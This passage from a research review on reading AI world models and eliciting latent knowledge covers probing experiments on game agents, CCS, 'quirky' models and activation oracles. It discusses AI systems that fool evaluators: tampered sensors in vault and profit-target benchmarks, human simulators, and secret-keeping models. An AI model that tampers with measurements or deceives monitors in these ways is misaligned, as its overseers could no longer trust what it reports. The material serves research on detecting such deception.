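One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which can't do much computation of their own. In the language experiment, a linear map came close to a perfect score only after a model with 410 million parameters had finished training, and its score roughly followed the model's own ability at the task, as we would expect if the map reveals what the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so the maps may have learned some of the task themselves.

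A linear map may also miss some concepts. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored a variable of an algorithm non-linearly, but they described small networks that learn to repeat sequences and store each symbol's position in the size of a vector, which a linear map can't separate out. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly. If people limit the map's complexity too strictly, they may miss the AI's representation of a theft, but if they limit it too loosely, they may find a theft that the AI doesn't represent. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no principled way to set the limit.

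ARC's counterexample to complexity penalties applies here too, since a limit could rule out the direct translator and leave the human simulator.

#### Interventions and new inputs

Interventions rule out some mistakes. A linear map might pick out a property that correlates with the labels but has no effect on the network's behaviour, in which case changing that property would leave the behaviour the same. But the experimenter has to use the map to make the change. She converts the activations into the algorithm's variables, alters one, and converts everything back. A powerful enough map can create the expected effect during the conversion. Interventions are therefore convincing only if the map's power is limited.

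Another reply is to test the map on unfamiliar cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. But when the names were familiar, the map worked even on sentences left out of training, so success on new examples can still be misleading. Testing on new scenes also won't expose a human simulator if people can label those scenes correctly.

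Engineers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map does equally well on that copy, its success is not evidence of what the trained network has learned. In the language experiment, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, so the information was apparently getting easier to read out. This comparison helps reject maps that would fit anything, but it doesn't help choose between "the diamond is there" and "people will think the diamond is there", because a trained network may represent both.

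### When a mapping exists, and when there is only one

For a mapping to exist, the AI's world model must distinguish every pair of cases that the human concept distinguishes. Competence at long-horizon goals guarantees this only if the goals are about the real states and the differences between cases come up often enough to affect the AI's success. If the human concept is a natural latent over observations that people and the AI predict in the same way, any latent that explains those observations will also contain it. An AI might well represent a concept that meets neither set of conditions, but people would then need evidence from the system itself that it does. If the user wants to work out for herself what other plans would do, the mapping must also give consistent results for every intervention in those plans.

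The mapping is unique only under further conditions. Two exact natural latents over the same observations determine each other, so they can differ only in how their values are labeled. The agreed predictions show which labels match, since the value that predicts heads 60% of the time in one model corresponds to the value that does so in the other. With approximate natural latents, different concepts can fit almost equally well, so people have to decide which translations to allow before searching, and find tests that only one of those translations can pass.

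None of the theorems shows that a particular trained network meets these conditions. In the vault example, a planner that is good at protecting the actual diamond may well represent where the diamond is, so a mapping could exist. But "the diamond is there" and "the diamond looks like it is there" would differ in only one case in 10,000, and a simple map might match either one. Finding out which one it matches would require staging a theft that fools both cameras.

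## Experiments on game-playing and simulated-world models whose true state is known

Games and simulations are the easiest places to test an ontology mapping because the experimenter always knows the true state of the world. She can score a mapping against the actual position of every piece and set up unusual positions as needed. Most of the networks in these experiments are small and have learned only one game, which makes them much easier to examine than a large general-purpose model.

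### Reading the activations and changing them

The usual way to build a mapping for such a network is to fit a probe:

1. Run the trained network on many games and record its activations after each move.
2. Use the rules of the game to work out the true state at each of those moments.
3. Fit the probe to predict the true state from the activations, leaving the network itself unchanged.
4. Score the probe on games it hasn't seen.

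The simplest kind is a linear probe. Suppose the activations are 512 numbers and the question is whether a square is black, white or empty. The probe has 512 weights for each answer. To score an answer, it multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, experimenters change the activations that the probe reads as "black" and check whether the network then behaves as if the disc were white. As controls, they make random changes of the same size, or fit the same probe to an untrained network.

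### Othello and the wrong question

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of squares, with nothing to indicate that there was a board. The trained network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made errors only 0.02% of the time.

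Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty were wrong about at least 20% of them, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, was wrong about only 1.7%. The same probe was wrong about 26% on an untrained network, so its accuracy depended on what the trained network had learned.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network was evidently using the stored board to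 predict moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple form. It represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The form had seemed complicated because earlier probes looked for black and white discs. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

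Algebra shows why the first linear probes failed. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is then black when *m* × *t* is +1 and white when it is −1. If the network stores *m* and *t*, a linear probe can only compute a total of the form *am* + *bt* + *c*. This total would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones, but no values of *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy that for all four combinations of *m* and *t*.

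| Turn | Disc belongs to | Colour | Total has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black | *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 |
| White | Opponent | Black | −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0 |
| White | Player to move | White | *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 |
| Black | Opponent | White | −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives *c* > 0, and adding the last two gives *c* < 0, so no weights satisfy them all. A linear probe can still find the empty squares, which make up about half the board on average. If it guesses the colour of the rest, it gets about 75% of all squares right, which matches the accuracy Nanda and colleagues measured for classifying squares as black, white or empty.

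This is a small, complete case of ontology mismatch. Humans describe the pieces by colour, while the network represents them by owner, so neither "black" nor "white" corresponds to a single item in the network. The two descriptions differ only in how they arrange the same information, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. The more powerful probe hid the mismatch because it performed this conversion internally.

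A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing. Somebody had to think of asking about owners. The researchers could then measure the jump from 75% to 99.6%, and so confirm that the new question was better, only because they had the true board to score against.

The simpler mapping also made the intervention more convincing. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding one fixed vector to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Sutter and colleagues raised the concern that a powerful map could create such an effect by itself, but a single addition is unlikely to do so.

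The network's board representation doesn't fully explain how it finds legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often finds them in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses shortcuts when few squares are left. Editing the board representation still worked in a test on 1,000 late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use the shortcuts alongside it.

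### Reading planned moves in Sokoban

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves and has no goal, so it has no plan to check. Sokoban is closer to the problem of task-directed AI. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid, and cannot undo some pushes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no separate component built in for predicting the results of its moves.

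They fitted linear probes for two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

The correct answers came from watching the rest of the game. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for that square, and did far better than a probe that read the board directly. This suggests that the network, not the probe, was predicting what would happen.

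The answers formed arrows from boxes to targets when laid out over the grid. In some games the arrows first traced an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the arrows predicted its later moves better.

To test whether the agent acted on these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type.

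| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, so the evidence is the gap between the columns. For the agent's own route, the gap is at least 60 percentage points in every layer. For the box's route, it grows from about 25 points in the first layer to more than 75 in the third.

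This comes closest, of the experiments on games, to inspecting consequences before an action. A person could see from the arrows where a box was going to end up and stop the agent before an irreversible push. But Bush and colleagues did not measure how often the arrows would have given that warning. The decoded plans often had flaws, such as a missing arrow, and an early reading might show a route that the agent was about to abandon. The probes could also be used only for the two questions chosen in advance. Their labels came from things the agent went on to do many times, so a disaster that had never happened would have provided no examples to fit a probe to.

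Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

### Chess concepts without a name

In Othello and Sokoban, the experimenters could list the concepts they were looking for, but a stronger system might rely on concepts that nobody has thought of. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a good test case because it became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so any resemblance between its concepts and ours can't come from copying people.

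AlphaZero's representation of chess has a good deal in common with human chess concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted linear probes for concepts such as king safety and whether a player is in check. They took many of these concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine with hand-written rules for judging a position, and wrote another 116 themselves. Many of the concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. When they predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from piece counts alone, the best weights settled close to the values that chess books give for each piece.

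But the resemblance did not always increase as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from the network, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. Its score for material, the total value of the pieces, became less readable in the later layers after 100,000 training steps. When McGrath and colleagues searched for patterns in the activations without specifying any concepts, most of what they found in the later layers remained unexplained. They also fitted new probes at every stage of training, so the results don't show whether a probe from an early stage would still have worked later, which someone would need to know to keep reading an AI while it learned.

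Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the unexplained part. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so every decision leaves a record of the line it preferred and the lines it rejected. They used this record to find concepts without naming them first:

1. Take positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagree about the best move.
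2. Record the network's activations along the preferred line, **z**⁺, and along a rejected line, **z**⁻.
3. Find a vector **v**, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that **v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ at every step. If AlphaZero is avoiding something, reverse the inequality.
4. Find other positions that fit the same vector, and use them to train an early version of AlphaZero that doesn't yet play these positions well. Drop the concept if this doesn't help with unseen examples.
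5. Drop the concept if activations from human games can reconstruct the vector as well as activations from AlphaZero's games can.

Step 4 removed 97.6% of the candidates, and step 5 removed 27.1% of the rest. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In one late layer, the inequalities held in 99% of unseen cases for concepts about which pieces were on the board, but in only 76% for Stockfish's concepts.

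The researchers then tried to teach 13 of the new concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
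|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because with that pattern of gains and losses the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

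The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They call the result a proof of concept.

For ontology mapping, the experiment gives modest support to one idea from ARC's game, which was to teach the evaluators more. People can apparently learn some of an AI's concepts from examples, even when there is no word for them. But the learners were world champions, and the score measures whether they chose AlphaZero's move, which they could do without having quite the same concept. The researchers found it hard to describe in words what the positions for one concept had in common. A user who has to approve a plan would need to know what the concept implies for the things she cares about, as well as which move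 the AI prefers.

### Good predictions and a bad map

Probes for single squares or concepts can all be accurate even if the model doesn't correctly represent how those squares or concepts relate to each other. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world that is ideally a homomorphism, meaning it preserves the relations between things. In a street map, these relations include which corner comes next after a left turn.

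Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained language models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each with a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". The most accurate model produced legal turns 99% of the time. To reconstruct the map its routes implied, the researchers kept the real intersections and added only the streets needed to account for the routes, resolving doubtful cases in the model's favor where they could. The resulting map contained streets with physically impossible directions. True routes with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone don't explain the impossible streets. The model also did much worse when the researchers forced it off its route three-quarters of the time.

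For two years this was strong evidence that a model can predict well without a coherent world model. Then *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the same kind of model and found a good map. For each intersection, the researchers averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new routes.

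The model also used these vectors. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to place the taxi at another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. The model chose the right turn for the new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used the vector for a random intersection. In a separate test of the street layout, a linear probe predicted the next intersection after a given turn with 89% accuracy.

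The result depended heavily on the training routes. The table compares three of the models.

| Training routes | Intersections read reliably | Next intersection read correctly | Rides completed despite forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The shortest-path model was smaller than the other two, but those two were the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore still looks plausible for the models trained on shortest paths, but it looks wrong for the model trained on random walks, which had the 99% score.

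That model still made illegal turns, mainly because its internal signal for the taxi's position became unreliable. It stores 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations by letting their vectors overlap, an arrangement called superposition. When a taxi has been driving for a long time and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in training, the position signal weakens. Vectors for other intersections then interfere and favour turns that are legal at those intersections. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, so many of these confusions don't lead to an illegal turn.

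Beckmann and colleagues tested the explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout each ride. The share of long rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so the change prevented about two-thirds of these failures. The share of rides completed despite forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so it prevented only about a quarter of the failures with detours.

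Someone checking a plan who judges a world model only by its outputs can mistake a good map for a bad one. But finding a good map inside the model doesn't make its next action predictable. In about a quarter of the illegal turns on long rides, the vector for the correct intersection was still the strongest, so a user could have read the taxi's position correctly without foreseeing that it would turn where there was no street.

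Vafa and other colleagues proposed a different kind of test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They fit a trained model to many small invented datasets, each consistent with the true world model, and studied how it extrapolated. If the model has learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits, it should tend to extrapolate in Newtonian ways. They found that a model trained on orbits predicted them well but failed to apply Newton's law of gravitation to new tasks. Planets' positions can be predicted without that law, as astronomers did for centuries before anyone knew it.

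The orbit model may have no representation of force for a mapping to find. But the taxi study suggests that a model can contain a structure and fail to use it in unfamiliar conditions. Beckmann and colleagues studied only taxi models, so we don't know whether the orbit model contains an unused representation of force.

### From closed worlds to open ones

The experiments show that ordinary training can produce a world model that people can read, even when the network never saw a board or a human game. The shortest-path taxi models show that prediction alone doesn't guarantee this. It is much harder to say how often training will produce a readable model in a richer world, because games leave out several of the difficulties of mapping a world model onto human concepts.

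One limitation is coverage. An experimenter can list the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares on an Othello board, but nobody can list all the side effects of painting every car on Earth, and the probes in these studies found only what someone had chosen to look for. The method that found unnamed concepts in AlphaZero could detect only those that affected its preference between lines of play. It would miss a consequence to which the AI was indifferent, as Mickey's broom was to the flood.

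The experiments also lack hidden information. In Othello the list of moves determines the board, and in Sokoban and chess everything is visible. A careful observer who knows the rules is never wrong about the position, so these experiments can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. None of the systems had an incentive to mislead a probe, and no planner searched for states that the probe would misread.

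Robots face both difficulties. Some use an explicit list of objects and relations written by engineers, but many newer ones rely on learned simulators that predict video or a compressed form of it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it loses track of hidden states or of what causes what. It adds that rare safety-critical failures may never appear in the training data. In that case, the simulator may not represent them.

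Simulations could supply some of what games leave out, because the experimenter can give a simulated robot a faulty camera and still know where every object is.

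## Experiments on making language models report what their evaluators cannot see

With language models, researchers can build something closer to ARC's vault than a board game is, because they can include facts that the people giving feedback can't see. Most of these experiments follow the same design:

1. Pick a fact that the researchers can check, such as whether a sum is correct.
2. Create cases in which the model's output, or the evidence an evaluator would have, points to the wrong answer.
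3. Fit a method for reading the model without using the true answers in those cases.
4. Compare the method's answers with the truth.

### A consistency test with no labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find what a model knows without using any true answers at all. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), they relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and expected few other properties inside a language model to follow that rule. Their method is called contrast-consistent search (CCS):

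1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the answer word itself no longer stands out.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability, *p*, that the text is true.

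The probe has no labels to match. Instead, it minimises the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. In a hypothetical example, the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas outputting 0.5 for both would give a loss of 0.25.

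A probe that got every answer backwards could do just as well on this loss, so Burns and colleagues scored the probe's output on the test questions both as given and reversed, and kept the higher accuracy. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

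"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions and wrong answers. Most of the models were not affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the first sign that the method might work when a model's output was wrong, although it came from a single model.

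### Banana, shed and Alice's opinion

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the text ends with the word "Banana". If the probe gives x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, the probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are at their minimum of 0.

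The theorem shows that such a probe is possible, but not that it can be linear. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same probability and score badly. To score well, a linear probe needs a direction in the activations that depends on the combination of the answer and the last word, much as colour in Othello depends on both owner and turn.

The experiments showed that such directions exist. Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a set of film reviews, each with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but with the added words their accuracy fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly, while others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

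Real documents are unlikely to end with "Banana", but they often contain people's opinions. In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied, and included her randomly assigned positive or negative verdict on each review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's verdict regardless of the review's content. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, but nearly half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion on the questions those views affected.

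This is a serious problem for using consistency to find a direct translator. A person's beliefs about the vault obey the same rule of negation as the facts, so the human simulator passes the test too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weakness to an assumption in CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS assumes that the next most prominent one is truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency tests to have similar trouble telling a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. A probe trained with labels can still find truth in the activations, so their results don't show that it is absent.

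### Models that go wrong for Bob

When labels are available, the question is whether a probe still tracks the truth in cases people cannot label. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 96 models, made by fine-tuning (further training) each of eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions. The fine-tuned models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, the mistake is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 21 + 34, the model should accept 55 when the prompt names Alice and 65 when it names Bob.

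In the most important test, a probe trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions was applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The model's output matches the right answer in Alice's prompts, so the probe could learn to track either. Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, show which one it learned.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth on his hard questions. A probe trained with true labels on Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, which closes 75% of the gap between the other two scores.

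| Method | Trained on | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on pairs of texts | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference between average activations | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 69% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

The last row weakens the case for CCS, which was designed to work without labels so that it could train on cases nobody can label. The best method also performed unevenly, recovering 92% of the gap on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere but 40% on science questions.

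Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's performance on the training questions was close to the best of any layer. An engineer can apply this rule without knowing any hidden answers, but the researchers chose it partly because they had seen that middle layers generalised better, and they needed the hidden answers to see that.

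The truth may be easier to extract from these models than from a system that had learned to fool people. They were trained on a great deal of ordinary text before fine-tuning introduced Bob's name, and the fine-tuning mostly made a small adjustment to their weights. When Mallen and colleagues let the fine-tuning change all the weights, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models with the small adjustment. A model rewarded for misleading evaluators throughout its training might represent the truth in a form that is harder to extract.

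They also tried a less ambitious approach, which flags unusual activity without identifying the truth. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far new cases deviated from that pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. One of these scored 0.88 even on questions about authors, where the model had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so it may have been detecting something about the prompt other than false answers. Such an alarm might still be enough for a vault owner to stop a plan.

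### Tampering with the sensors

Unlike Bob's mistakes, which come from a name in the prompt, the problem in the vault comes from an action that interferes with the evidence. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns this problem into four text tasks in which several measurements can all indicate success when the real outcome is failure.

One task is a version of the vault written in Python. The vault is a list containing an object called Diamond, and snippets of code for a protector and a robber act on it. Three measurements check the shine of the shiniest item, the hardness of the hardest item, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one example, the protector's code fixes the shine reading and the printed description at the values a diamond would give. The robber then takes the diamond and leaves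 a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements still look right.

In the trusted part of the training data, the code is simple enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements are accurate. In the untrusted part, a method is given the measurements but not the truth. It must score real successes higher than fake ones, so a reporter that only predicted the measurements would be of little use.

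Roger and colleagues compared several methods, including these:

- **Trusted examples only:** Train the model to recognise success on the trusted cases and hope that it generalises.
- **Evidence of tampering:** Train a probe to recognise cases in which the measurements disagree, because these often contain failed attempts at tampering. Then look for the same signs in cases where the measurements agree.
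- **Removing the measurement signal:** Delete the direction in the activations that indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then train a probe for success on the trusted cases.

As an upper limit, they trained another model on the true answers.

| Task | Hidden fact | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
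| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Did it make the money? | Three checks by an auditor | Probes for evidence of tampering did best, but were far from the limit |
| Text that a model has revised | Did the last condition apply? | Three properties of the revised text | Clear gains over the baselines, still short of the limit |
| Computer programs | Is the program correct? | Test cases | No method closed much of the gap |

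For the Python vault, the paper's discussion of the results states that no method came close to the limit, but its summary table lists four as coming close.

On the stories, probes trained on the trusted examples scored below 0.5. They tended to rank fake successes above real ones, so copying a pattern from the easy cases was worse than guessing. The probe for evidence of tampering avoids this problem, but it depends on failed attempts at tampering. Roger and colleagues point out that two of their tasks contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence. A very capable planner might not leave any either, if it fooled every sensor on its first attempt.

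The tampering in these tasks also came from researchers, or from models following their instructions. No AI learned to tamper for reward, and no planner searched for ways to evade the finished detector.

### Asking the activations in English

A probe can only answer a question that someone chose before training it. More recent work tries to remove this limit by training a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) call such models *Activation Oracles*.

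To ask a question, a user runs the target model on some text and records an activation, **v**. She then writes a question for the oracle and puts a placeholder in front of it. As the oracle processes the placeholder, the program adds **v** to its activation there, **h**, after scaling the two to the same size:

**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| · **v**/|**v**|.

The user can supply many activations at once, each with its own placeholder. The oracle begins as a copy of the target model, so the added activation is already in a form that it can partly use. Training then teaches it to put the contents into words, using about a million examples of three kinds:

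- Questions about instructions that the target model received, such as what tone it should take.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
- Requests to predict the text just before or after the activations. No person has to label these, because the text provides the answer, and they make up about 600,000 of the examples.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, as in the game Taboo. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When the secrets were instructions that reach the model in encoded form, the oracle scored 59% and the best such earlier method scored 52%. On two of three kinds of secret, the oracles matched or beat the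 best method that used only ordinary prompts.

The oracles had learned from the original models and had never seen activations from the secret-keeping versions, which suggests that the skill carries over to some changes in the target model. But fine-tuning for a single secret is a small change, and a user may not always have an earlier version without the behaviour she is looking for.

In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned the target models on facts about 100 invented people. The target model was then given only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favourite food or sport from the activations. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, was right 35% of the time. When asked directly, the openly available models answered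 more than 80% of the questions. The activations for a name may not contain all the facts about the person, so it isn't clear how much the oracles could have found.

Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles are often wrong, and that they answer even when they have little information because they were not trained to express doubt.

### Whether the oracle is reading anything

For someone checking a plan, a fluent wrong answer is worse than no answer. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the published oracles on a model reasoning through ordinary problems. They found that 49.4% of the answers were too vague to be informative, such as that the model was uncertain about its calculations. Other answers were made up. When the model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, one answer was that the model lacked information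 about the number of fish caught on the first day.

Correct answers can also be misleading. An oracle that has learned to reconstruct nearby text can answer from that text, which the user could have read herself. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, calls this text inversion and attributes many apparent successes to it. The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. In tests on facts that Chinese models tend to censor, it did as well or better without activations.

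An experiment by Jakkli and colleagues separated a model's written reasoning from its internal state. They wrote pairs of puzzles, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, and found 54 phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear with either version. In a third condition, they gave the model the incomplete puzzle but inserted the exact phrase from its work on the complete one.

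| Puzzle | Phrase given to the oracle | Oracle says information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the model's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete | From the model's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

The first and third rows have the same words but different puzzles behind them, and the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases. Its answers apparently followed the words. (The activations at such short phrases might contain little trace of the missing fact. A probe that could tell the two conditions apart would settle that.)

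The oracles did help with some tasks. They could detect that someone had pushed the model slightly towards talking like a pirate before the change was visible in its writing. In a test of only 15 questions, they also chose the right one of four explanations for a change of direction in the model's reasoning 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the text.

### Better oracles and a different way of marking them

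Some of these failures come from the training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to write training questions. That model split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. These questions, together with activations from several layers and some smaller improvements, raised the overall score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The answers were also less vague, but the oracles still often made things up.

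Bauer and colleagues argue that some of the earlier results were too pessimistic. On one test for whether a model was going along with its user's opinion, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always said "No". It still tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when that was the correct answer, with an AUROC of 0.83. This bias toward "No" can't fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' weak result on a similar task, because their figure of 0.60 was already an AUROC.

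Bauer and colleagues also suggest asking the same question several times. On the Taboo words, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases. Checking for agreement helps when mistakes are random, but a human simulator would pass the check because it would make the same mistake every time.

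*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, training two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody can directly check what an activation means, so the method scores a description by how accurately the second model rebuilds the activation instead of comparing the description with a label.

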